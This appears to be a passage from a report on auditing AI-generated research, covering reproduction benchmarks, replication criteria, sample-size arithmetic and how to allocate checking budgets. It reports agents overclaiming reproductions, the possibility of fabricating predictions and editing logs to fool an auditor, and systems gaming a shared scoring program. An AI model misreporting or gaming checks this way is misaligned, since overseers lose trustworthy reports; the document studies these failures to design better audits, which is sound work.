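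| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 3.03 |

Every agent did worst when it had to write the code. Missing code may not be the only reason. The papers in that group also needed more computation (an estimated 630 GPU-hours in total, compared with 143 for the Run group), and scores fell as required computation rose. Papers without code may also describe their methods less clearly.

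The agents rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used 29 percent of their allowance on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild something checked it against a published value before starting the compute-intensive run. A rebuilder should do the same, and an auditor who receives a failed rebuild should ask for those intermediate checks.

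The agents judged their own success poorly. They reported 128 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

RECLAIM's auditor inspects the evidence and recalculates scores from saved output, but it never reruns the experiment. It can catch a false accuracy figure when the saved predictions are genuine, but if an agent invents the predictions too, the recalculated score will match the false one. The agents could also edit the folder that held their command logs, and the benchmark did not check for such changes. Fabricated results could therefore go undetected if the predictions and logs matched them, though nothing suggests that this happened often.

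Three people also graded the 396 attempts that got started, one person per attempt. The auditor's verdicts on which attempts succeeded matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But the human graders worked from the same files as the auditor, so the score measures whether the model grades as a person would, and a fabrication that both missed would count as agreement. PaperBench's fresh run is less vulnerable to such fabrications.

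The success rates probably understate what the best current agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. No person attempted the same tasks. In 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target, and the researchers can't tell whether the agent, the hardware, the random seed or the paper caused the miss. For comparison, they cite Raff (2019), who reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers, or 64 percent, without the authors' code.

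A failed rebuild is stronger evidence against a paper when the rebuilder usually succeeds with sound papers. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers are wrong and that a wrong result never survives a rebuild. A rebuilder who succeeds with 90 percent of the sound papers will fail on 8 of them and on all 20 wrong ones, so 20 of the 28 failures, or 71 percent, involve wrong papers. An agent that succeeds with only 15 percent of the sound papers, the best rate in RECLAIM's Reimplement group, will fail on 68 of them, so only 20 of its 88 failures, or 23 percent, involve wrong papers. Since 20 percent of all the papers are wrong, the auditor learns almost nothing from one of this agent's failures. A success from the same agent would still be informative if it wasn't copied or tuned. Before using an agent to cast doubt on papers, an auditor should measure how often it can rebuild results that are known to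 be right.

### Changing only the engine

Some audits replace one important part of a program and keep the rest. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system for computational materials science that includes this kind of check. In its one case study, the system investigated how molecules involved in making methanol affect where zinc atoms sit in a copper alloy. Its main results came from density functional theory (DFT), a slow method based on quantum mechanics. An auditor agent separately recalculated the direction of the main trend with CHGNet, a machine-learned approximation of how atoms interact, and compared the result with MACE, another such approximation.

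This is a partial rebuild. It can show that a trend depends on one engine, but it applies both engines to the question that the original system chose. The engines may also share errors, because researchers usually train such approximations on DFT results.

Changing the engine made a large difference elsewhere in the project. A fast approximation had suggested that most of the molecules barely affected the zinc, but DFT showed that they made it less favorable for zinc to move to the surface in 14 of 17 cases. The system then used the fast method only to decide which calculations to run first. When two engines disagree, the auditor has to know which is more reliable, and here it was clearly DFT.

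A second engine would not have fixed the study's most serious mistake. The draft paper claimed that the molecule formate had opposite effects on two copper surfaces because the surfaces have different shapes. The auditor agent noticed that the surfaces also had different amounts of formate on them, a mismatch that would have remained in any engine. The system ran new calculations with matched amounts and found that formate drew zinc to both surfaces at low concentration. The effect reversed on one surface, but only at a higher concentration, so the draft's explanation was wrong. Fei and colleagues built the system and ran the case study themselves, so the case shows what such an audit can catch but doesn't measure how often it does.

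### Why new data are needed

A flawless rebuild on the original data can reproduce a false finding. The sample may be unusual, the labels may be wrong, or the original system may have tried many analyses until one fit those data.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that AI agents' findings in the empirical sciences are only hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. They point out that a programmer can test code against its specification immediately, but an agent that keeps reanalysing one dataset mostly produces more explanations that fit it. To illustrate this, they gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded with analyses that Fa and Culjak consider defensible.

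The two results conflict less than they seem to. For each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre, the first agent found a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068. The second agent found a rise of 0.005 points, with an interval from a drop of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect or to rule it out. The example supports the narrower point that an agent can steer an analysis towards the conclusion it was told to reach. Data from new participants would test the link between vitamin D and depression better than a third analysis of the same survey.

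Requiring an experiment for every claim would go too far, because some events, such as financial crises, can't be rerun. Auditors can instead use data from another country or period to test whether a pattern holds elsewhere, though this may not reveal its cause.

### When has a replication succeeded?

Researchers use several criteria, and the same replication can pass one and fail another. Three are common:

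- The new result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.
- The original estimate falls inside the new study's 95 percent confidence interval.
- An estimate that pools both studies is significant.

Suppose an original study compares two groups of 64 people and finds a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.85. The table shows three possible replications, using a standard error of √(2/n) for n people per group and weighting each study by its size in the pooled estimate:

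| New study | New estimate and interval | Significant, same direction | Original estimate inside new interval | Pooled estimate and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 per group | 0.25 (−0.10 to 0.60) | No | Yes | 0.38 (0.13 to 0.62), significant |
| 250 per group | 0.25 (0.07 to 0.43) | Yes | No | 0.30 (0.14 to 0.46), significant |
| 64 per group | 0.10 (−0.25 to 0.45) | No | No | 0.30 (0.06 to 0.54), significant |

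The first two replications have the same estimate but opposite verdicts on the first two criteria. The larger one shows that there is probably an effect and that the original study overstated it, which a pass or fail verdict would hide.

Each criterion has a weakness. Small replications can fail the significance criterion even if their estimates match the original perfectly, but they pass the interval criterion too easily because their intervals are wide enough to include almost any value. Pooling counts the original result as evidence that it replicated. In the last row, the new study found very little, but the pooled estimate is still significant because of the original result.

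Pooling the original and new estimates is especially risky for AI-generated research. If a system reported only the best of twenty variants, averaging its estimate with an unbiased one still gives a result that is biased upward. An auditor who doesn't know how the system selected its result should rely on the new data alone. The audit report should give the new estimate with its interval and the criterion the auditor chose before collecting the data.

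### How large should the new study be?

The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant result if the effect is real. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group for 80 percent power is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 5 percent, and the 0.84 from the target of 80 percent power. For a difference of 0.5, the formula gives about 63, and a small correction raises this to 64.

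An auditor might plan a replication with 64 people per group because the paper reported a difference of 0.5. If the true difference is 0.25, the standard error with 64 per group is about 0.177, so an estimate has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. That is 0.10, or 0.57 standard errors, above the true value, and an estimate will be that high only about 29 percent of the time. The replication would therefore fail about 71 percent of the time even though the effect is real, and two replications in a row would both fail about half the time.

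The auditor needs roughly 250 people per group for 80 percent power to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Halving the difference quadruples the required sample, because sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

Published effects are often too large because a small study may reach significance only if it overestimates the effect. If the original study also had 64 people per group and the true difference was 0.25, it could reach significance only by finding a difference of at least 0.35. A journal that publishes only significant results would then print an estimate at least 40 percent too high, even if everyone involved was honest. In SCORE's replications, the typical correlation shrank from 0.25 to 0.10, and detecting the smaller effect would take roughly six times as many observations. It is better to plan a replication around the smallest effect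 that would still matter than around the published one.

In machine learning, the observations may be test documents or training runs instead of people. A thousand new documents can be easy to collect, but they don't replace training runs with new random seeds, because a single lucky run will probably do well on all of the documents.

### Repeating cancer experiments

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology shows how much harder this is in a laboratory. The Center for Open Science and Science Exchange, a company that connects researchers with laboratories for hire, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Reviewers had to approve each protocol before the work began. The team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

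Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. None of the 193 experiments was described well enough in its paper for the team to design a protocol without asking the original authors. For 41 percent of the experiments, the original authors were very or extremely helpful, but for 32 percent they were no help or did not reply. The data needed to calculate the original effect size were public for only four experiments. Once laboratory work started, two-thirds of the approved protocols needed changes, and the team could make only some of those changes.

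Nature's *Half of top cancer studies fail high-profile reproducibility effort* (2021) reports that the project took eight years and cost $2 million. That is about $40,000 per completed experiment, including the cost of planning experiments that were never finished.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results using several criteria for success, five of which suited all the effects that the original papers had reported as numbers. Of 97 positive effects, 40 percent met at least three of the five. Of 15 findings of no effect, 80 percent did, though this is a small group, and a replication too weak to detect anything may seem to confirm such a finding. For positive effects, the median effect size in the replications was 85 percent smaller than in the original experiments. If a true effect were that much smaller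 than the published one, a study would need about 44 times as many animals or samples to keep the same statistical power.

These rates don't apply to all cancer research, because the team chose prominent papers and could finish only the experiments for which it had the materials, information and money. A repeat could also fail because of an unrecorded difference in cells or reagents. Still, most of the planned experiments never produced a result, in large part because information was missing.

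### Laboratory tests of AI-generated findings

Laboratories have started to test hypotheses from AI systems, but the published cases are mostly first tests by the system's developers or their collaborators. *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robin, a biomedical research system that proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness in old age. Researchers on the project tested the drug on retinal cells in a dish, with encouraging results. This is evidence of an effect on those cells, but it isn't an independent replication and doesn't show that the drug would help patients.

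A case involving Google's Co-Scientist is closer to an independent test. Researchers at Imperial College London had already worked out, in experiments they had not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. When they gave the system the question, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. Since the experiments came first, nobody could have designed or interpreted them to favour the system's answer. However, parts of the explanation were already in published papers, so the match is better evidence that the hypothesis was right than that the system found something new.

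Retests by an independent laboratory still seem scarce, and they matter more as AI systems propose more candidates. If a laboratory tests 40 useless drugs at the usual 5 percent threshold, about two will appear to have an effect by chance. A paper about those two could report its measurements accurately and pass every check on its code. If a second laboratory repeated the experiment, each of those drugs would have only a 1 in 40 chance of again showing a significant effect in the same direction.

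## How should a limited checking budget be divided?

A language model can read a paper for less than a dollar, but repeating a single cancer experiment has cost about $40,000. Nobody can pay for every level of audit on every paper, so an auditor has to decide which check to run first, which papers get the next one, and how much to spend on papers that look fine.

### What each level costs

Published figures for the money and time spent on checking are patchy, and few measure the same thing. The best figure for reading by a model comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that their system reviewed 22,977 submissions in under 24 hours for less than $1 each. The system read only the papers, and OpenAI donated the model use. For human reading, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who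 May Submit*, estimate that reviewing the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 took about 184,000 expert hours, assuming two hours per review and three reviews per paper.

*ReproBridge* reports that model fees for re-running 36 papers with agents that run code ranged from $392 with Gemini 3.8 Flash to $3,480 with Claude Opus 5. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build AI tools for biology, reports an average cost of $21.06 per attempt, about half of it for computing. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers and runs new experiments in response to AI reviews. It gives some idea of what extra machine-learning experiments cost, although it isn't an audit.

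| Level | Cost | Time | What the figure covers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | No figure found | No figure found | | |
| Reading the paper, by a model | Under $1 per paper | Under 24 hours for 22,977 papers | One AI review | Biswas and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Reading the paper, by people | No figure found | 6 hours per paper | Three reviews, at an assumed two hours each | Arbuzov and colleagues, November 2026 |
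| Reading code and logs | No figure found | No figure found | | |
| Re-execution, by an agent | $11 to $97 per paper | No figure found | Model fees only | *ReproBridge*, November 2026 |
| Re-execution, by an agent | 25 million tokens per paper; no price given | 40 minutes per paper (median) | Repeat audits of ten papers | *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, October 2026 |
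| Re-execution or rebuild, by an agent | $12 per attempt, $66 per confirmed success | No figure found | Model fees and computing | Salunkhe and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Re-execution or rebuild, by an agent | $21 per attempt | No figure found | Model fees and computing | *ReproBAIT*, October 2026 |
| Robustness check, by agents | Tens of dollars per paper | No figure found | Alternative analyses of existing data | Gao and Xiao, 2026 |
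| Robustness check, machine learning | No audit figure found; $65 per paper for a revision with new experiments | 9 GPU-hours | Five rounds of AI review and revision | *AppliedScientist*, September 2026 |
| Re-execution and robustness check, by people | No figure found | 13 active days per team | Economics and political science articles | Brodeur and colleagues, 2026 |
| Independent rebuild, by people | No figure found | Over 48 hours | Rebuilds still less than half complete at 48 hours | Starace and colleagues, 2025 |
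| New-data replication | About $40,000 per completed laboratory experiment | Eight years for 50 experiments | Cancer biology | Nature, 2021 |

Consistency checks run as ordinary code, so they probably cost very little. The lack of a cost figure for reading code and logs is a bigger problem, because reading them can expose most of the faults found in AI-generated papers.

Agents have also changed the relative costs of checks, so reading is no longer always cheaper than running the code. If an expert's time is worth $50 an hour, a careful two-hour reading costs $100, slightly more than the most expensive re-execution in *ReproBridge*.

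The price of an attempt can also understate the price of a successful reproduction. Salunkhe and colleagues spent $4,835 on 396 attempts, and 73 succeeded, so each confirmed reproduction cost more than five times as much as an attempt. Computing made up 78 percent of the total, although the agents used only 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours available to them. On the papers with the largest allowances, 96 GPU-hours each, they used 6 percent of the time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. A shared pool of computing time that agents draw on as needed would tie up less money than a fixed allowance for each paper.

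Improved packages also cut model fees, by 17 to 24 percent in *ReproBridge*, or about $17 per paper for Claude Opus 5. These figures exclude the cost of preparing the packages, so the savings matter most for papers that several people will re-run.

### Which check should come first?

Suppose that an audit ends as soon as a paper fails a check. A reading costs $5 and fails 30 percent of papers, and a re-execution costs $50 and fails 50 percent. If the auditor reads first, only 70 percent of papers go on to re-execution:

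$5 + 0.70 × $50 = $40 per paper on average

In the reverse order, every paper gets the $50 check and half of them go on to the reading:

$50 + 0.50 × $5 = $52.50

The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let checks A and B cost *a* and *b*, and let them fail a share *p* and *q* of papers. Running A first costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and running B first costs *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. The first is smaller when *qa* < *pb*, which is the same as

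*a* ÷ *p* < *b* ÷ *q*

So the auditor should start with the check that has the lowest cost divided by its probability of failure. For the reading, that is $5 ÷ 0.30, or about $17 per failure, and for the re-execution it is $50 ÷ 0.50, or $100 per failure.

If failures are independent, the rule works for any number of checks. Any order that breaks it has two neighbouring checks the wrong way round. Swapping them lowers the cost of that pair and leaves the cost of the other checks unchanged, because the same share of papers passes both checks in either order. Repeating these swaps leads to the order given by the rule.

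The cheapest check doesn't always come first. If the $100 expert reading replaces the $5 reading and the failure rate stays at 30 percent, the reading's score rises to $333. Re-execution should then come first, because that order costs an average of $100 per paper, compared with $135 if the reading comes first.

How to divide the budget depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In the first round of the audit at STAI-X 2026, 85 of 133 results produced no fresh output, but 68 of those 85 needed no action from the authors. If every unsuccessful run counts as a failure, the failure rate is 64 percent and a $50 re-execution has a score of $78. If only the 20 results that needed action count, the rate is 15 percent and the score rises to about $333, level with the expert reading. An unsuccessful run should therefore end an audit only if it reveals a problem with the study.

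The rule minimises cost without accounting for mistakes, so a useless check that fails every paper would score very well because it ends every audit immediately. The rule also saves nothing for an auditor who wants a full list of faults so that the authors can repair the paper, because that auditor has to run both checks in either order.

Failures of different checks are rarely independent. With two checks, this doesn't affect the average cost, which depends only on how many papers pass the first. With three or more, the auditor should use each later check's failure rate among papers that passed the earlier ones. If a reading already removes most of the papers that would fail re-execution, re-execution will find few new failures for its $50 and may belong later in the series.

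### What does a flag show?

A check's recall and false-flag rate determine how much a flag changes the probability that a paper is faulty. Suppose that 40 percent of 1,000 papers are faulty, which is close to the share with serious method-code mismatches in Google's audit. Suppose also that the check has 72.8 percent recall and a 36.0 percent false-flag rate, as Dong measured for a model reading scientific code.

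| | Faulty papers | Sound papers | Total | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 291 | 216 | 507 | 57% |
| Not flagged | 109 | 384 | 493 | 22% |
| All | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40% |

The same update is quicker to calculate with odds. The starting odds of a fault are 40 to 60, or 0.67. A flag multiplies them by recall divided by the false-flag rate, 0.728 ÷ 0.360, or 2.02. The new odds are 1.35, which is a probability of 57 percent. The absence of a flag multiplies the starting odds by 0.272 ÷ 0.640, or 0.425, and the probability falls to 22 percent.

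An auditor who rejected every flagged paper would throw out 216 sound ones, more than a third of all the sound work. Accepting the unflagged papers would let through 109 faulty ones. A flag from this check should therefore send a paper to the next audit level, where a more reliable check can determine whether it is faulty. This matters even more when the research system is good, because if only 10 percent of its papers are faulty, 82 percent of the flagged papers will be sound.

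Two checks whose flags are equally reliable can differ greatly in how reliable their passes are. Dong cites a study by Chelate and Heuer (2026) in which language models caught planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time but also flagged 17 to 50 percent of the correct scripts. If a check caught every faulty paper and also flagged half of the sound ones, a flagged paper would again have a 57 percent chance of being faulty, but an unflagged paper would certainly be sound. Real checks are unlikely to do this well, since the flaws in the study were planted. Still, an auditor who looked only at the share of flags that were right would miss the difference between the two checks.

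How much does the noisy reading save? Suppose it costs $5 and a deeper check finds every fault. The auditor reads all 1,000 papers, then runs the deeper check on the 507 flagged ones and on a random tenth of the others. The comparison is an auditor with the same money who skips the reading and runs the deeper check on papers picked at random:

| Price of the deeper check | Total spent | Faults found with the reading | Faults found without it |
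|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $32,800 | 302 | 262 |
| $500 | $283,000 | 302 | 226 |

The reading helps only modestly, raising the share of faulty papers in the deeper check from 40 percent to at most 57 percent. If only flagged papers get the deeper check, the reading lowers the cost per fault found once the deeper check costs more than about $23. Below that, the auditor does better to spend the whole budget on the deeper check.

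### When two checks miss the same faults

It's tempting to multiply the error rates of successive levels. If two checks each have 70 percent recall, each misses 30 percent of faults. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, if their misses are independent. If they miss exactly the same faults, they still miss 30 percent together, and the second check has found nothing new. With a correlation of *r* between the misses, the share that both miss is

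0.09 + 0.21*r*

so even a correlation of 0.5 leaves 19.5 percent of faults undetected, more than twice as many as multiplication suggests.

The result also depends on which papers get the second check:

| Papers that get the second check | Faults caught if misses are independent | Faults caught if both miss the same ones |
|---|---|---|
| Those that passed the first | 91% | 70% |
| Those that the first flagged | 49% | 70% |

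In the ordering example, papers move to the second check only if they pass the first, so the second can catch what the first missed. When only flagged papers move up, a fault that the first check misses never reaches the second. The second check can then remove false flags but can't improve recall. An audit that uses flags this way needs another way for papers that passed to reach the second check.

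Repeated readings by one model catch many of the same faults. In Dong's tests on general code, one reading caught 10.7 percent of faults, and eight together caught only 30 percent. If the eight readings had been independent, they would have caught 1 − 0.893⁸, or about 60 percent.

Combining different kinds of check can do better. The rule-based program and the model together flagged 112 of Dong's 140 faulty datasets, close to the roughly 114 expected if they had missed faults independently. But 20 of the 28 datasets that both missed had the same fault, the shuffled target column. If this fault were common in real data, the pair would do much worse than multiplying their miss rates predicts. An auditor should therefore test for overlap in what the checks miss separately for each kind of fault.

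People and models also seem to notice different things. Biswas and colleagues report that, in a survey after the AAAI-26 trial, 46.6 percent of committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions from people who chose to respond, not measured error rates, but they suggest that a second reading by a person adds more than a second reading by the same model.

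### Random deep audits

The only way to find out what the early levels miss is to thoroughly check some of the papers that passed them. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example picks 50 of the 493 unflagged papers at random and finds faults in 11. That is 22 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 13 to 35 percent, which suggests that about 108 of the 493 papers are faulty. If deep audits of the flagged papers have found another 291 faulty papers, the reading's recall is about 291 ÷ 399, or 73 percent.

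Without that sample, the auditor would know about the 291 faults but not whether they were most of the total or a small part of it. Several of the audits of AI-generated papers have this gap, including the one that used FabScore. Checking a random sample of the claims that FabScore had verified would have given a rough estimate of its recall without a search for every fabrication.

Random audits can also put a ceiling on the fault rate of a whole collection. If 5 percent of papers are faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen papers are all sound is 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5 percent at *n* = 59, where it is 4.9 percent. So after 59 clean audits in a row, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the fault rate is below 5 percent. Stricter claims take many more:

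| Fault rate to rule out | Clean audits in a row |
|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

A plan that allows one faulty paper in the sample needs 93 audits, not 59, to support the same 5 percent claim. The auditor has to choose between these plans beforehand, since adding papers after finding a fault gives the collection a second chance to pass. Small batches need fewer audits. For a batch of 100 papers, 45 clean audits are enough to rule out five or more faulty ones, because the sample covers nearly half the batch.

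These numbers assume that a deep audit catches every fault. If it catches 70 percent of them, a collection with a 5 percent fault rate will fail 3.5 percent of audits, and the auditor needs 85 clean ones. If even the deepest check the budget allows can't detect a certain kind of fault, clean audits provide no evidence about it, however many there are.

Time and money limit what an auditor can claim. The Institute for Replication's teams spent 13 days on an article, and at that rate 59 audits would take 767 working days. At the price of the cancer experiments, 59 replications would cost about $2.4 million. A small auditor may have to settle for 14 deep audits and the much weaker claim that fewer than one paper in five is faulty.

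Sampling is also meant to deter people from gaming the early levels. Dong warns that someone who knows an auditor's limits could exploit them, for instance by fabricating results consistently so that the numbers pass tracing. This carries no risk if papers that pass tracing are never checked further. Suppose a false result is worth $1,000 to the person submitting it and being caught would cost them $20,000. Cheating then stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds 5 percent. If a deep audit has 70 percent recall, the auditor has to sample a little over 7 percent of the papers that pass.

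This calculation applies to people who run AI research systems and have something to lose. It doesn't apply to a system that fabricates results because its instructions or tools are faulty, although a random audit can still reveal the fault and prompt its developers to fix it. In either case, the auditor should draw the sample after the bundle arrives, so that nobody can prepare the chosen papers more carefully than the rest.

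### Which papers deserve more scrutiny?

The probability of a fault is only half of the decision. The other half is how much harm the fault would do. A deeper check is worth its price when

probability of a fault × recall of the check × harm if the fault goes unnoticed > cost of the check

Suppose a $50 check catches 70 percent of faults. One paper has been flagged, which gives it a 57 percent chance of a fault, but hardly anyone will use the paper, and a mistake would waste only $100 of somebody's time. Checking it is worth about $40, which is less than the check's price. Another paper has no flag and a 22 percent chance of a fault, but a laboratory is about to spend $10,000 following it up, so the same check is worth about $1,540. The auditor should check the second paper, even though the first looks more suspicious. This calculation ignores the cost of false flags, and estimates of harm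 are usually rough, but they are good enough to separate cases this far apart.

**Stakes.** A result that could affect medical treatment, public policy or the safety of equipment deserves deeper checks than one that affects only a benchmark score. But the choice of high-stakes targets can be partisan. Pielke, who has used AI to replicate his own research on hurricane damage, describes a recent dispute over an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers written by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Their estimates of income and wealth concentration are used to argue for a wealth tax. The audit alleged 53 major defects and 94 major contested choices, though it found nothing severe enough to overturn a core result outright. Zucman called it an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before a vote on a wealth tax in California.

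Work with that much influence is a reasonable target. However, the auditors didn't release their code or data. And without the same audit of comparable papers by other economists, you can't tell from a count of alleged faults whether these papers are worse than usual. Such an audit would be easier to trust if auditors first published their rule for choosing papers and then applied it to everyone.

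**Surprise.** An unexpected result is more likely to be wrong, even if the study is well run. Suppose a test detects 80 percent of the ideas that work and gives a false positive for 5 percent of those that don't. If half of the ideas tested work, 94 percent of the positive results will be correct, but if only one in 20 works, that falls to 46 percent. A claim that contradicts strong earlier evidence therefore needs more checking than one that fits it. Unsurprising papers should not get fewer checks as a result, because their faults could then be missed.

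**Later reliance.** A fault does more damage if other studies build on it, which can happen quickly when an AI research system starts from its own earlier results. Clarus allows for this by letting an audit's outcome trigger a human review or reassign the task, as Guo and colleagues describe. Most papers will have few users, and an auditor can't always tell which ones will matter. So it makes sense to do the early checks on arrival and put off the ones that take the most work until someone plans to use the result. This works only if the full bundle is still available then, including any outside model or dataset that the code calls.

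Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a similar approach for conference reviewing. An AI first returns a fifth of the papers as not ready. Researchers with other submissions then rank short summaries of the rest, and only the top 300 of every 1,000 papers submitted get full reviews. In the simulation, this takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of 6, and it accepts 95.5 percent of the papers ranked in the top 3 to 10 percent, compared with 74 percent under the current system. The result depends on untested assumptions about how well people judge summaries. It also concerns selecting good papers rather than finding faults. Arbuzov and colleagues note that an unsound study can rank well on its summary, so an auditor shouldn't use summaries to decide whose code to check.

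Brodeur and Barbarioli propose an automated checking system that would publish maps showing how unverified claims spread through citations and which groups of collaborators produce unusually fragile results. Researchers and funders could use these maps to decide where human replication would be most useful.

All such schemes can be criticized for concentrating checks where someone already suspects a problem. In the 1,000-paper example, 109 of the 400 faults are in papers that the reading didn't flag, and an auditor who follows only flags will never find them. The records will then seem to confirm that the reading works, because every fault found will be in a flagged paper. Using those records to improve the reading will make it better at catching the kinds of faults it already catches, but it will still miss the rest.

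Every paper should have some chance of a deep audit, and papers that matter more should have a higher chance. Suppose 500 papers have passed the early levels, and 100 of them are high-stakes. The auditor samples one in two of the high-stakes papers and one in 20 of the others, which makes 50 and 20 audits. These find 5 and 4 faulty papers. Each faulty high-stakes paper stands for two, and each of the others stands for 20, so the estimated total is 5 × 2 + 4 × 20 = 90 faulty papers, or 18 percent. Dividing 9 faulty papers by 70 audits would give 13 percent, which is too low because high-stakes papers make up most of the sample and were faulty less often. The 18 percent is imprecise because most of it comes from four papers. An auditor who needed a better estimate would have to move some of the budget from the high-stakes papers to the ordinary ones.

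## Who can audit, and what does a passed level mean?

A check's recall depends on who does it, and a pass is only useful if readers know what it covers. In a randomised trial, researchers working without AI found more than twice as many serious coding errors as researchers with an AI assistant, though the models in that trial are now about two years old. There is much less evidence about how independent an auditor has to be.

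### People, AI or both?

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, describe the trial, in which 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, formed 103 teams at seven one-day events in 2024. The organisers assigned each team at random to one of three conditions:

- Human-only teams could not use AI.
- AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked.
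- AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT. They could not read the article, code or data themselves, but they could run ChatGPT's code on their own computers if it failed to run it.

Each team had seven hours to assess a published social science study. They had to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks. The organisers called an error major if it could affect the study's claims. A good robustness check had to be clear, feasible, new and relevant to the method's credibility.

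| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 31 of 33 teams (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Average time to reproduction | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
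| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

The organisers had already reproduced every selected result with only small changes, such as new file paths, so every failure in the first row was due to the team rather than the paper. A journal that counted a failed run against a paper would have been wrong in 63 percent of the AI-led attempts.

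The only significant difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams was that human-only teams found more major errors. This difference was barely significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049) but clearer after adjusting for differences between teams and events (p = 0.006). Human-only teams using the statistics program Stata found more major errors than any other group, so the advantage may depend on the software or on who uses it. The assisted teams may have found fewer because they relied too much on ChatGPT, but the trial didn't test this.

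No group was good at finding errors. The average team missed 85 percent of the known errors, and the trial's estimates imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78 percent of them. A pass from a team of three researchers after a day's work is therefore weak evidence that the code has no errors.

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and AI-led teams had to pass files back and forth by hand. Current agents work directly on a computer and are much better at re-execution, as Alizadeh and colleagues' benchmark showed. The 37 percent figure is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The result on major errors may be out of date too, but we can't tell from tests of re-execution.

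A newer, much smaller test suggests that models still need human help to find errors of reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study by Alexis Akira Toda, who gave several models four published theory papers containing errors that Toda had helped identify or correct. No model found a true error without substantial human guidance, although ChatGPT Pro sometimes built counterexamples and corrected proofs. Toda still expects a competent person with a frontier model to do better than current peer review.

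### Shared blind spots

A model that audits its own work may repeat the false assumption that caused a mistake. Suppose it writes an analysis on the assumption that a library function skips missing values, when the function counts them as zeros. If the same model later audits the code, it will probably judge the line correct. The assumption remains even in a new conversation, where the model no longer has its earlier reasoning.

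A model from another vendor was trained differently, so it may not share the mistake. It may also be less biased towards the first model's style. But vendors train on much of the same text and aim for the same benchmarks, so both models could still have learned a common misconception.

To measure what a different vendor adds, researchers would need models from two vendors to audit both their own work and each other's. These invented recall rates show why:

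| Auditor and author | Vendor B's model is simply the better auditor | A different vendor helps |
|---|---|---|
| A audits A | 30% | 30% |
| B audits A | 50% | 50% |
| A audits B | 30% | 50% |
| B audits B | 50% | 30% |

Someone who tested only the first two pairs would see a 20-point gain both times and couldn't tell whether independence had caused it. The researchers would also need false-flag rates, because a model might flag more of another vendor's output whether or not it contains errors. Dong's comparison of auditors from two vendors can't isolate the effect, because one Claude model wrote all the code. Using another vendor is still a sensible precaution, but an audit report shouldn't present it as proof of independence.

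AI judges may also favor AI writing. Pielke describes a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington that compared AI reviews of papers with strong, paid human reviews. An AI judge preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs. Former journal editors, who didn't know which was which, preferred it in 26 of 30. The editors' preference suggests that the AI reviews were good, and the AI reviews also contained fewer incorrect claims than the human ones. But the AI judge never preferred a human review, which is a reason to have people check a sample of its verdicts.

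### Is the validator separate from the goal?

Independence also depends on whether the audit uses the same scoring program that guided the AI research system's search. If it does, the system can exploit a flaw in the program and then pass the audit. This happened in Google's audit, where three systems earned higher scores by moving values into the wrong columns of a table.

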